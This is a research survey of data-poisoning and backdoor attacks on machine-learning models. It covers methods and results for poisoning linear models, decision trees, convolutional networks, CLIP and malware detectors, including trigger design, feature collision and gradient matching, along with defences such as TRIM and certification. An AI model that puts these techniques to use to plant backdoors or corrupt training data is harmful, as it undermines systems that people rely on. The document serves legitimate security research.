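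Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used this kind of gradient to attack a classifier that places its boundary to leave a wide gap between two classes. They trained it on 100 images to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, 4 and 0). They then took an image from one class, gave it the other class's label, and adjusted its pixels step by step, retraining the classifier after each step. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Mislabeling the image without changing its pixels raised the error much less. The adjustments were partly visible, as the foot of the 7 straightened until it looked more like a 1.

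They also ran the attack on artificial data with two features and 25 points per class. With a straight boundary, the damage grew without limit as the poisoned point moved outwards, so they had to confine the point to a box. With a kernel that allows a curved boundary, the search stopped at a peak in the damage, located among the data. This may be an early hint that a more flexible model can keep the damage local, though one small artificial dataset can't establish it.

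Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the training data is generally an unrealistic assumption, and that the attacker also needs control of the labels.

Jagielski and colleagues attacked regression models, which predict a number rather than a class. The attacker can choose the false answer from a continuous range, and optimising it together with the features made the attacks stronger. They tested four kinds of linear regression on house prices, loan interest rates and doses of the blood thinner warfarin, using 1,400 records from each dataset, a third of them for training. Poison rates ranged from 4% to 20% of examples. In the worst case, poisoning raised the mean squared error to 155.7 times that of the clean model.

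At a poison rate of 20%, the attack changed the predicted warfarin dose by a median of 139% under LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights. At 8%, it changed the predicted dose by 75% for half of the patients. These rates are high for an attacker who can contribute only a few records, but 8% of such a small training set is about 40 examples.

The attacker doesn't necessarily need the victim's data. When Jagielski and colleagues built the poison from a substitute dataset, the resulting error was between 0.89 and 1.30 times that of the original attack in 10 of 12 comparisons. A cruder attack, which drew points from a distribution resembling the training data and pushed them to the corners of the permitted range, took a fraction of a second instead of several minutes. It was usually weaker, but on the loan data with LASSO it did 11% more damage. The loan data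 did not fit a line well even before poisoning, and all the attacks did less damage there than on data that were close to linear.

The same paper proposes a defence called TRIM. It fits a model to a random subset of the data, keeps the points closest to that model, refits, and repeats until the result stops changing. In most of the experiments, it brought the error to within 1% of the clean model's. But the defender must specify how many points to discard, and the procedure can end up discarding the wrong ones.

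In the five-point example, suppose TRIM keeps five of the six points. If the poison is (4,0), TRIM discards it when starting from five of the six possible subsets. If the poison is (10,0), TRIM discards it only when the starting subset leaves it out. Otherwise the poison pulls the line so close to itself that a clean point looks like the outlier.

Later work on regression is divided on whether defences work. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, tested a new defence on 26 datasets and concluded that it effectively mitigated the attacks they considered. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) claims the opposite in its title.

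### Poison that survives filtering

Data sanitisation removes anomalous-looking examples before training. Koh and colleagues tested five such defences with a linear support vector machine. Some removed points far from the centre of their class or from their nearest neighbours, while others removed points that a first model fitted badly or that lay outside the main directions of variation in the data. Each defence discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class, and the attacker could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data.

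The older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried did not get past these defences. Their own attacks did, because they kept each poisoned point within the limits that the defender would accept and placed the points close together, so that each had near neighbours and looked ordinary. Koh and colleagues proved that this clustering does not weaken an attack on a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression if the permitted region for each class is convex, because two distinct points, one per class and repeated as often as necessary, can produce any model that a more varied set of the same size could.

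A spam filter's error on the Enron emails rose from 3% to 24%, and the error in telling positive from negative IMDB film reviews rose from 12% to 29%. The error on photographs of dogs and fish rose less, from 1% to 8%, and the error on handwritten 1s and 7s hardly changed.

One attack splits the two-level problem into easier parts. It first chooses a bad model that still fits the clean data fairly well, then looks for poisoned data that would make training produce that model. On two processor cores, the attack took 27 seconds to reach 17% error on Enron, compared with 286 minutes for the gradient method, which also used a graphics card.

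This attacker is unusually well informed, knowing the clean data, the training procedure and even the test set. The data stealth is only partial, because the poisoned emails are word counts that pass automated filters but may not correspond to any grammatical sentence. The attack also has little behavioural stealth, because the test error is 24%.

Koh and colleagues also report that stronger regularisation can make a model more vulnerable. It limits the influence of any single example, but it also makes the model less able to fit the few poisoned points separately, so the poison can distort the rest of the model. This is compatible with Manoj and Blum's result that regularisation can leave a training error that reveals the poisoning, because regularisation may both make an attack easier to detect and make the resulting model worse.

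### Why some datasets resist

*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested four leading attacks on undefended linear models. The attacks mostly performed alike on any one dataset, but the results differed greatly between datasets.

To explain this, they projected the data onto the direction that the clean model uses to separate the classes. Along it, they measured the distance between the class averages, the standard deviation within the classes, and the width of the range where the attacker may place poison. The table gives their results for support vector machines with 3% poison. Adult is a dataset of census records, and the other new names are pairs of handwritten digits.

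| Dataset | Clean error (%) | Increase (points) | Separation / standard deviation | Separation / permitted width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, filtered | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

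Clean accuracy is a poor predictor of vulnerability to poisoning. Suya and colleagues removed the emails near the decision boundary from Enron, and this filtered version has the lowest clean error but the largest increase in error under poisoning. Adult has by far the highest clean error, but poisoning barely raises it (Adult's two ratios cover only the records that the clean model classifies correctly).

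A short proof explains why the permitted width matters. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is at least 1 for every misclassified example and grows with the distance on the wrong side. Under the clean model, one poisoned example can therefore cost at most 1 plus the permitted width, measured in units of the model's score. Training chooses the model with the lowest total loss, so the poisoned model's total can't exceed what the clean model would have on the same data. Leaving out regularisation, this gives

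$$\text{error after poisoning} \;\le\; \text{clean loss} + \varepsilon\,(1 + \text{width}),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. With a clean loss of 0.05 and 3% poison, a width of 2 limits the error to 14%, while a width of 10 allows up to 38%. Good separation and low variance help by reducing the clean loss. The bound covers every possible attack, including ones that nobody has found yet, but it may be far above the real damage.

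In Biggio and colleagues' experiments on digits, one poisoned image in about 100 raised the error by more than 10 points. In later experiments on 1s and 7s, 3% poison raised it by only 2.4 points. Koh and colleagues' set of 1s and 7s has 13,007 training images, so the earlier, larger increase was probably due in large part to a very small training set.

Model capacity relative to the amount of data may partly explain the differences. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the digits dataset had 784 features and 13,007 examples, Enron had 5,116 features and 4,137 examples, and IMDB had 89,527 features and 25,000 examples. The attacks did the most damage on the two datasets with the most features per example, but these are also the two made of text, and four datasets are too few to separate the two explanations.

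Suya and colleagues describe their finding only as a correlation. When they protected Enron with sanitisation, the ratio of separation to permitted width rose from 0.01 to 0.11, higher than for dogs and fish. Yet the attacks raised the error to 28.8%, compared with 34.8% without the defence. Narrowing the permitted range evidently does little when the classes overlap as much as they do in Enron.

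### Decision trees and their ensembles

Leverage works differently in a classification tree. A test such as "more than three links" only checks which side of a threshold an email falls on, so an email with a thousand links counts no more than one with four. Trees are instead vulnerable because they choose each test by comparing scores, and a few examples can change which test scores best.

In a hypothetical training set of 10 spam and 10 honest emails, nine spam emails and one honest one have more than three links, so a test for links misclassifies two emails. Eight spam emails and one honest one come from an unknown sender, so a test for the sender misclassifies three. The decision tree therefore puts the links test at the top. An attacker then sends two spam emails with few links from an unknown address, and both enter the training set with the correct label. The links test now makes four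 mistakes and the sender test still makes three, so the sender test moves to the top. Different emails then reach each branch, and the program has to choose all the lower tests again. The new tree may still classify most emails as before, so a large change in structure doesn't necessarily cause a large loss of accuracy.

The gradient methods above are a poor fit for decision trees, because small changes to the poison often have no effect on a tree until one of them changes the test at a node. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (2024) focuses on attacks on these models.

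A random forest dampens the effect because each tree learns from its own random sample. If each sample consists of 22 draws with replacement from the 22 emails, about 36% of the trees never receive a given poisoned email, and only about 40% receive both. Forests usually also restrict each test to a random selection of features, so the trees differ more. Averaging the trees helps less when poison is a substantial share of the data, because nearly every sample then contains about the same share. A forest also gives a weaker guarantee than Deep Partition Aggregation, since one example can affect well over half of the trees.

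Boosting lacks this protection, since later trees may keep correcting for a mislabelled example. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) poisoned 10% of the training data of a boosted-tree malware detector, and the effect varied significantly with the program that generated the poisoned examples.

A proof that a decision tree is safe from poisoning must cover every dataset the attacker could have produced. If any 10 of 1,000 training examples might be poisoned, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose which 10 to remove, far too many to retrain the tree for each. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) addresses the problem of certifying trees.

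One way to avoid the enumeration is to reason with ranges. Suppose the best test makes 30 errors, the runner-up makes 80, and the attacker can add up to 10 examples. The best test will make at most 40 errors and the runner-up at least 80, so the choice can't change. Repeating this check for each test on the input's path and for the majority vote in the leaf is enough to certify one prediction. If two ranges overlap, the proof must follow both possible tests, and it may fail even when the prediction is safe.

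### When the features are fixed

Training a linear model on the same data gives essentially the same result every time, so experimenters can attribute a change in error to the poison rather than to a random starting point. Attacks on linear models show how much damage is possible and proofs set an upper limit on it, a combination that few experiments on neural networks can provide.

A linear model does not learn its own features. To test how much the features matter, Suya and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate trucks from ships, using features from image networks trained on clean data. The same poisoning budget increased the error less when the network was deeper or had trained longer. The error increase had a correlation of −0.98 with each of their two ratios. A more capable network can therefore make the linear model on top of it harder to poison, at least when the network's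 training data are clean.

If poison also enters the network's training data, it can change the features themselves, which a linear classifier on fixed features can't reproduce. Experiments on a few thousand emails also can't show how a model with billions of parameters memorises rare examples. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* used logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest as a transparent baseline. It leaves to future work whether convolutional networks and vision transformers would be easier to poison or hide the attack better.

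## Attack experiments on convolutional networks

A convolutional network learns its features from the same images that may contain the poison, whereas a linear model uses features chosen by people, such as word counts. This difference makes some parts of an attack harder and others easier.

Attackers cannot use the exact gradient that Jagielski and colleagues used on regression models, because a network's loss has many minima, and which one training reaches depends on the random starting weights and the order of the images. To calculate how one pixel of the poison affects the trained network, an attacker would have to trace its influence through every step of training, which *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) calls intractable for deep networks. Attackers therefore rely on approximations, so a failed attack is even weaker evidence of safety for a convolutional network than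 for a linear model.

A network can learn a rare pattern, such as a sticker, alongside its main task by developing a detector for it and leaving its other features almost unchanged. A linear image classifier has only one weight per pixel, so whatever it learns about the sticker's pixels also affects every ordinary image that is bright in the same place.

### Backdoors

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) first attacked a small convolutional network that reads handwritten digits. They added falsely labelled copies of training images, each with one bright pixel in a corner that is normally dark. For all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false label, the network gave the attacker's label to more than 99.9% of test images with the bright pixel, and its error on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points above a clean network's. The attack still worked when poisoned images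 made up only 10% of the training set. In some runs they had to adjust the training settings before the network would learn both to read ordinary digits and to respond to the pixel, which a dishonest contractor could do but somebody who only uploads images could not.

They then attacked a detector of US road signs, using a dataset of 8,612 photographs. The poisoned images showed stop signs with a small sticker and were labelled "speed limit".

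| Sticker | Clean accuracy, all signs (%) | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs (%) | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (clean network) | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

Overall accuracy hardly changes, except with the bomb sticker, but accuracy on real speed-limit signs drops by 4 to 12 points. A customer who tested each class separately might have noticed this drop. Gu and colleagues trained only one network per sticker for this attack, so part of the drop may be due to chance.

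The backdoor also partly survived retraining. When Gu and colleagues kept the convolutional layers of a poisoned network and retrained the rest on clean Swedish signs, the trigger lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, compared with a drop from 72.7% to 70.2% in a network that had never been poisoned. Some neurons in the poisoned network's last convolutional layer responded only to the trigger, a kind of trace that detection tools look for.

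Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, who can add a few images but knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. They attacked face-recognition networks using a dataset of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. Adding five slightly varied copies of one photograph, labelled as somebody else, gave the attack a 100% success rate in all ten repetitions. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% without poison. This is close to a targeted attack, because only near-copies of that photograph trigger it.

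A trigger that anybody could wear required more poisoned images. With 57 images of people in purple sunglasses, the success rate was about 90%. When Chen and colleagues made the glasses faint in the training images, 57 images were still enough for the sunglasses, but the same number gave a success rate of only 7% for large black-framed reading glasses. With 577 poisoned images, every pattern they tried exceeded 90%. They suggest that sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face.

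The 57 poisoned images in the sunglasses attack were about 0.01% of the dataset, but they would be roughly a tenth of the pictures under the target's name, because the dataset has fewer than 500 images per person on average.

Some backdoors are harder to plant. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tested two clean-label backdoors that succeeded on only 48% and 2% of triggered images at a poisoning rate of 10%.

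### Fixed and learned features

Chen and colleagues also attacked a network in which all layers except the last had been trained on clean faces and then kept fixed. An attack using a faint cartoon pattern needed 1,154 poisoned images to reach 93% success on this network, whereas 230 had been enough to reach 96% on a network trained from scratch. The two networks had different designs, so the fixed layers may not explain the whole difference.

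Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, isolate the effect of learned features in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The attacker takes a share $\pi$ of one class, shifts those examples a distance $\alpha$ in the trigger's direction, and relabels them. In a linear model, the poison tilts the boundary by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A triggered test input also lies a distance $\alpha$ further along, so the total effect is proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. A model that can also use the square of a feature gives that square a weight proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. The triggered input's squared feature is about $\alpha^2$, so the effect is proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$. To keep the same success rate with less poison, the attacker needs

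$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2} \;\text{(linear)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4} \;\text{(learned feature)}.$$

Seddik and Seddik compared a linear model with one that uses a learned feature. If the attacker uses a hundredth of the poison, the trigger has to be 10 times stronger against the linear model but only about 3.2 times stronger against the model with the learned feature. They also tested artificial data that matched the averages and spread of handwritten 3s and 8s. With 1% of one class poisoned, the same trigger succeeded 97% of the time with the learned feature and 15% without it, while clean accuracy was the same. They then trained a network with its features nearly frozen and again with its features free to change. The second version needed a weaker trigger at every poison rate they tried.

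The theory assumes that the learned feature is already aligned with the trigger, although in trials training found a direction with 60–95% of the maximum overlap. Seddik and Seddik connect their result to the near-constant poison count that Souly and colleagues found in language models, but it only partly explains that finding, because in their formula a trigger of fixed strength needs a fixed share of the data. In a dataset 100 times larger, the same number of poisoned examples would need a trigger 3.2 times stronger, so dilution should still matter, though less than in a linear model.

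A stronger trigger doesn't always help the attacker. According to *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), attack success in regularised linear models peaks at a certain trigger strength and then declines, and experiments with ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, showed the same pattern.

### Feature collision

All the poisoned images in Gu's and Chen's experiments had false labels. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, wanted a network to misclassify one particular image, the target, using only poison with correct labels. Their method matches the poison to the target in the network's features, the values in its second-to-last layer. If $f(x)$ stands for these features, $t$ for the target and $b$ for an ordinary image from the class the attacker wants, the poison is the image $x$ that minimises

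$$\|f(x)-f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|^2.$$

The first term moves the poison towards the target in feature space, while the second keeps it looking like $b$ to a person. Training then tends to put the poison and the target in the same class, as with the altered speed-limit sign described earlier.

Shafahi and colleagues took a network that had already learned its features and retrained only the last layer to tell dogs from fish. In 1,099 trials, each with a different target, the attack succeeded every time with one poisoned image, and average accuracy fell by 0.2 points from 99.5%. The last layer had more weights (2,048) than training images (1,801), so it could fit every image, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues warn that 100% success is not generally possible. The result agrees with Manoj and Blum's theory, in which spare dimensions make an attack possible, although their proof concerns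 backdoors.

When all the layers could change, a single poison failed because the network adjusted its early layers until the poison no longer resembled the target, and the boundary in the last layer hardly moved. Shafahi and colleagues therefore made 50 poisons from different images and blended a faint copy of the target into each, which reduces the data stealth. On a small network trained on CIFAR-10, this attack succeeded about 60% of the time with a bird as the target. They ran 30 trials for each setting, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 40% and 75%.

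Fixed features made Chen's cartoon pattern harder to plant but made feature collision much easier. This is probably because Chen's attacker chose a pattern without seeing the network, whereas Shafahi's attacker knew the network's weights and designed the poison to exploit them. The fixed features happened to detect Chen's pattern poorly. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable when the attacker knows the weights, but this does not establish that it works on other architectures.

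### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues matched gradients instead of features. In each step, training moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss on the current images, and the gradient determines that direction. If the attacker could put the target into the training set with a false label, its gradient would push the network towards the mistake. A reviewer would catch the false label, so the attacker alters correctly labelled images until their average gradient points the same way:

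$$\nabla L(\text{target},\ \text{false label}) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla L(\text{poison}_i,\ \text{correct label}).$$

The poisons' gradients need to match the direction of the target's gradient only on average. Suppose a network has two weights and the target's gradient is (3, 4). The gradients of two poisons, (1, 0) and (0.2, 1.6), point to either side of that direction, but their average, (0.6, 0.8), matches it exactly. The average is only a fifth as long as the target's gradient, so each training step moves the network less toward the attacker's goal, but training takes many steps.

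Ideally the match would hold throughout training, but that isn't feasible, so Geiping and colleagues match only the direction, and only for one network they have already trained on clean data. This takes about as much computation as one pass through the training set. By their count, an earlier method called MetaPoison, which simulates a few training steps to see the poison's effect, needed the equivalent of almost 9,000 passes.

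"Witches' Brew" reports the first targeted attack to work on modern networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet dataset of more than a million photographs. To attack a 34-layer ResNet, the attacker altered 0.1% of the images and changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker knew the network's architecture but not its starting weights or the order of the images. This is better evidence about large networks than the CIFAR-10 results, because the network learned all its features from the poisoned data and the images were larger.

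### Why lowering overall accuracy takes more poison

The attack by Chen and colleagues used only 57 images. They note that earlier poisoning studies, most of which aimed to lower overall accuracy, typically let the attacker control a large part of the training set, such as 20%. Shafahi and colleagues cite an 11-point loss of accuracy from 3% poisoned data as evidence that deep networks fail badly, but Steinhardt and colleagues obtained that figure with a linear classifier of film reviews.

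A simplified classifier shows why lowering accuracy takes many more poisoned examples than planting a backdoor. Suppose it gives each new image the most common label among similar training images, and that the training set consists of 100 groups of 600 similar images. To lower accuracy by 10 points, the attacker has to outnumber the clean labels in 10 groups, which takes about 6,000 false labels, or 9.1% of the enlarged set. That happens to equal Kearns and Li's limit for 90% accuracy. Ordinary pictures don't have the backdoor's sticker, so images with the sticker form a group that contains no clean images, and a handful of poisoned examples may be enough. Real networks generalise from one group to another, and a clever attacker can probably do better than this, but the clean data still counteract only the attack on accuracy.

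Seddik and Seddik's formulas show the same contrast. For small amounts of poison, backdoor success rises in proportion to $\pi$, while clean accuracy changes in proportion to $\pi^2$. Cutting $\pi$ from 1% to 0.1% therefore shrinks the effect on backdoor success by a factor of 10 and the effect on clean accuracy by a factor of 100. Their poison was not designed to lower accuracy, but Halder and colleagues proved a similar square law for any poison if the loss is smooth enough.

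A network's flexibility may also limit this kind of damage, because it can fit a few strange examples separately, as Shafahi's network did with the single poisoned example. Greater capacity could therefore make a network easier to backdoor but harder to damage in this way.

### Carlini and Terzis on dataset size and model size

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, varied dataset size and model size separately, which few experiments do. They studied CLIP, an OpenAI design that learns from captioned web images instead of labelled ones. In their experiments, a convolutional network turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and another network does the same for each caption. Contrastive training makes the embeddings of an image and its own caption more similar, and those of the image and other captions less similar. The finished model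 can classify an image without further training by checking whether the image's embedding is closer to that of "a photo of a cat" or "a photo of a dog".

The attacker adds images with misleading captions. A misleading caption gives less control than a false label, because training can match an image to its misleading caption by moving the caption's embedding instead of the image's. Carlini and Terzis used many different captions so that moving the image's embedding was the simpler solution.

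Three poisoned pairs among 3 million caused 40% of 32 trained models to misclassify a chosen image. A backdoor required more poison, and 300 patched images (0.01% of the set) gave a success rate of about 50%. These tests used almost 10,000 hours of processor time, so the size series used a steadier measure that needed only 8 models per setting.

This measure, the backdoor z-score, shows how much more alike two images become when both carry the trigger:

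$$z = \frac{\text{mean similarity with trigger} - \text{mean similarity without}}{\text{standard deviation without}}.$$

In one poisoned model, pairs of ordinary images had a similarity of about 0.1 and pairs with the trigger about 0.78. The difference of 0.68 was about five standard deviations, so $z$ was about 5, while a model that ignores the trigger scores near 0. (The printed formula divides by the variance, but Carlini and Terzis describe the result in standard deviations.)

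With 300 poisoned images, the score stayed almost constant for datasets of between 50,000 and 3 million images, although the poison rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned images, it stayed high for datasets of up to a million images and then declined. All the models trained for 30 passes, so each poisoned image appeared about 30 times regardless of the number of clean images. This may partly explain why the number of poisoned images mattered more than the poison rate.

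The attack worked more reliably on larger models. It never succeeded on a model with 1 million parameters. With 5 million, the score was 5.4 in some runs and 0.3 in others, which suggests that a model of that size learned the trigger either fully or hardly at all. With 30 million, the score was always between 5.1 and 5.9.

This is some of the most direct evidence that capacity makes a backdoor easier to plant, but it has limits. The backdoor failed in all eight of the smallest models, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 30%. The larger models were also more accurate, so the smallest may have failed to learn the trigger for the same reasons they learned the main task less well. The z-score measures whether triggered images end up close together, not whether they end up near the attacker's label. The series stops at 30 million parameters because larger models were too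 expensive to train, so it can't show whether susceptibility keeps rising or levels off once a model has enough capacity for the trigger.

### Width, depth and training length

More recent work doesn't settle these questions. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) offers a proof that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in a common type of network. The proof relies on theorems that require sufficiently wide networks, but it doesn't show that wider networks are more susceptible. Seddik and Seddik compared frozen with changing features but did not vary width or depth, so their experiments neither confirm nor contradict Carlini and Terzis on model size.

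*BadDepth* (2025) varied training length in four models that estimate distances from a single photograph. The backdoor had some effect after five passes through the data, and longer training did not harm the models' normal performance. The attack was already strong at a poison rate of 5%, and higher rates began to degrade the models. If backdoors generally form this early, stopping training a little sooner would not prevent them. The protection that Suya and colleagues found from longer training and more layers applied only to networks trained on clean data.

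Geiping and colleagues found that matching only the direction of the gradients worked very well on most of their networks, but that for small and especially thin networks, also matching the length could make the attack stronger. Comparing networks of different widths with the same attack might therefore make thin ones look safer than they are, because the attack suits them less.

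## Comparisons of different model types trained on the same poison

The most direct way to test whether an attack carries over from one kind of model to another is to train both on the same poisoned data. If a tree ensemble and a neural network learn from identical examples, any difference in outcome must come from the models or their training.

Some experiments compare model types by training them all on the same poisoned examples, which measures how well the poison transfers between models. Others use the same attack method to make separate poison for each model, which measures how susceptible the model is to an attacker who knows it. An attack may have a low success rate in a transfer test only because the attacker built the poison for a different model.

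### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, studied transfer for indiscriminate attacks. Their attacker optimises the poison against a stand-in model, the surrogate, and the victim then trains something else on it. Let $g$ be the gradient of the victim's loss on clean data with respect to the features of a poisoned example. It shows which small change to that example would do the victim the most harm after training. An attacker who has only the surrogate follows the surrogate's gradient $\hat g$ instead. For small changes of a fixed size, this attacker achieves a fraction

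$$R = \frac{\hat g^{\top} g}{\|\hat g\|\,\|g\|}$$

of the increase in loss that full knowledge would allow. $R$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

Suppose an example has two features and the victim's gradient is (2, 1). A step of length 1 in that direction raises the victim's loss by about 2.24. If the surrogate's gradient is (1, 2), the cosine between the two gradients is 0.8, and a step of the same length along the surrogate's gradient raises the victim's loss by about 1.79. If the surrogate's gradient is (1, −2), the cosine is 0 and the poison has no effect on the victim, even if it works well on the surrogate.

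Gradient alignment determines only what fraction of the possible damage transfers to the victim. The actual damage also depends on the size of the victim's own gradient, which tends to be larger in models with weaker regularisation. Demontis and colleagues warn that comparing gradient sizes makes sense only within one learning algorithm, so a support vector machine with larger gradients than a neural network isn't necessarily more vulnerable.

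The experiments testing the theory used handwritten 8s and 9s, with 500 clean training images and up to 125 poisoned ones (20% of the enlarged set). The surrogates were linear classifiers and support vector machines with curved boundaries, each in a strongly and a weakly regularised version. The victims also included random forests, fully connected networks and a convolutional network. When the attacker knew the victim model, the poison did more damage to the weakly regularised version of each algorithm. In transfer tests, the best surrogate was usually one regularised about as strongly as the victim, and closer alignment between surrogate and victim was associated with more damage.

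Random forests were quite robust, as were neural networks when the poison came from strongly regularised linear models. Demontis and colleagues suggest that forests and networks have enough capacity to fit the poisoned examples without changing how they classify the rest. That is plausible, but the attacker had no practical way to optimise this kind of poison against either directly. The experiment therefore shows that poison built for simpler models transferred poorly, and an attack designed for forests or networks might do much better.

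Poisoned images optimised against weakly regularised classifiers looked almost unchanged, while those optimised against strongly regularised ones were visibly altered. Poisoned data may therefore be easier to disguise when the victim model is more flexible, at least for this attack.

The result on regularisation conflicts with Koh and colleagues' report that stronger regularisation can make a linear model more vulnerable to an indiscriminate attack. The two groups used different datasets, attacks and limits on the poison, and nobody seems to have isolated which of these differences matters. Until that is known, it would be unwise to treat lower capacity as a general defence against indiscriminate attacks.

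### Boosted trees against a neural network

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) compared two very different models on one large dataset. The attacker submits to an open malware collection harmless programs that share a particular combination of feature values, and antivirus engines correctly label them harmless. If the detector learns to associate that combination with harmless software, malware that has it may get through.

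The attack chooses the combination by estimating how much each feature contributes to a model's decisions. This method works for both trees and networks, so the same procedure can target either. The training set held 600,000 programs with 2,351 features each. One detector was a boosted ensemble of 100 trees. The other was a four-layer network trained with 50% dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off half the units at random. Both performed well on clean data.

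When the attacker could choose features freely and poisoned 1% of the programs, a trigger of 8 features reduced the tree ensemble's detection of triggered malware to less than 3%. At a poison rate of 0.25%, the ensemble still missed more than half of the triggered malware. The neural network was generally more resilient. Its detection rate fell to 5% with a trigger of 32 features and below 1% with a trigger of 128. The size of the trigger affected the network more than the number of poisoned files did.

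One possible reason is that a tree tests one feature at a time, so a few well-chosen tests can isolate the poisoned programs. Dropout discourages a network from relying on so few features.

But this ranking did not hold when the attacker could change only the 17 features that are easy to edit in a real program. With 1% poison and a trigger made of rare feature values, the network caught only 41% of the triggered malware, while the tree ensemble caught 59%. With a stealthier trigger that imitated harmless programs, the trees caught 83% and the network 85%. Networks therefore do not always resist this attack better than trees.

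Triggers also transferred between the two models. A trigger designed on the network cut the trees' detection by about 82 points at a poison rate of 1%. Triggers designed on the trees also worked against the network, but Severi and colleagues used a different selection strategy for them, so the results don't show which model's triggers transfer better.

They also planted backdoors in a random forest that checks PDF files and a linear support vector machine that checks Android apps. Detection of triggered malware fell to 21% in the random forest at a 1.5% poisoning rate, and to 43% in the support vector machine at 2%. The datasets and features differ too much to rank these models by susceptibility, but all four types learned a clean-label backdoor.

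### The backdoor learning slope

A tree ensemble and a neural network differ in many ways at once. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, instead changed single settings within one type of model. (Several of them also wrote the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded*.) They write the training objective as

$$L(D_{\mathrm{tr}}, w) + \beta\,L(P_{\mathrm{tr}}, w) + \lambda\,\Omega(w).$$

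The first term is the loss on clean training data and the second is the loss on the poisoned examples. The third is a penalty on complexity, such as the sum of the model's squared weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The number $\beta$ sets how much the second term counts, from not at all at 0 to fully at 1.

The backdoor learning curve plots a model's loss on test inputs with the trigger against $\beta$. The model is fitted separately for each value of $\beta$, and the loss counts the attacker's label as correct. A steep drop in the curve means the model learns the backdoor readily.

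The backdoor learning slope is the steepness of the curve at $\beta = 0$. To calculate it, one first needs to know how the fitted weights $w^{*}$ begin to move as the dial turns. The gradient of the training objective must stay at zero as $\beta$ changes, which gives

$$\frac{\partial w^{*}}{\partial \beta} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_w L(P_{\mathrm{tr}}, w^{*}),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the objective. Multiplying this by the gradient of the triggered test loss with respect to the weights gives the slope. The last step rescales it,

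$$\theta = -\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(\text{slope}),$$

so that 0 means the model is not starting to learn the backdoor and values near 1 mean it learns very fast. The calculation needs only the clean model and the poisoned examples, so a developer can compare many settings without retraining on poisoned data each time.

A model with two weights shows why regularisation matters. Suppose that 90 clean examples share an ordinary feature with weight $v$, and 10 poisoned examples share a trigger with weight $w$. To keep the arithmetic simple, no example has both. The model should output 1 for every example, and it minimises

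$$90(1-v)^2 + 10\beta(1-w)^2 + \lambda(v^2 + w^2).$$

The solution is $v = 90/(90+\lambda)$ and $w = 10\beta/(10\beta+\lambda)$. Near $\beta = 0$, the trigger's weight grows at a rate of $10/\lambda$, and the loss on a triggered input falls twice as fast, with a slope of $-20/\lambda$. The table gives the weights at full poisoning ($\beta = 1$).

| λ | Weight of ordinary feature | Weight of trigger | Slope | θ |
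|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | −20 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.33 | −1 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.31 | 0.05 | −0.1 | 0.06 |

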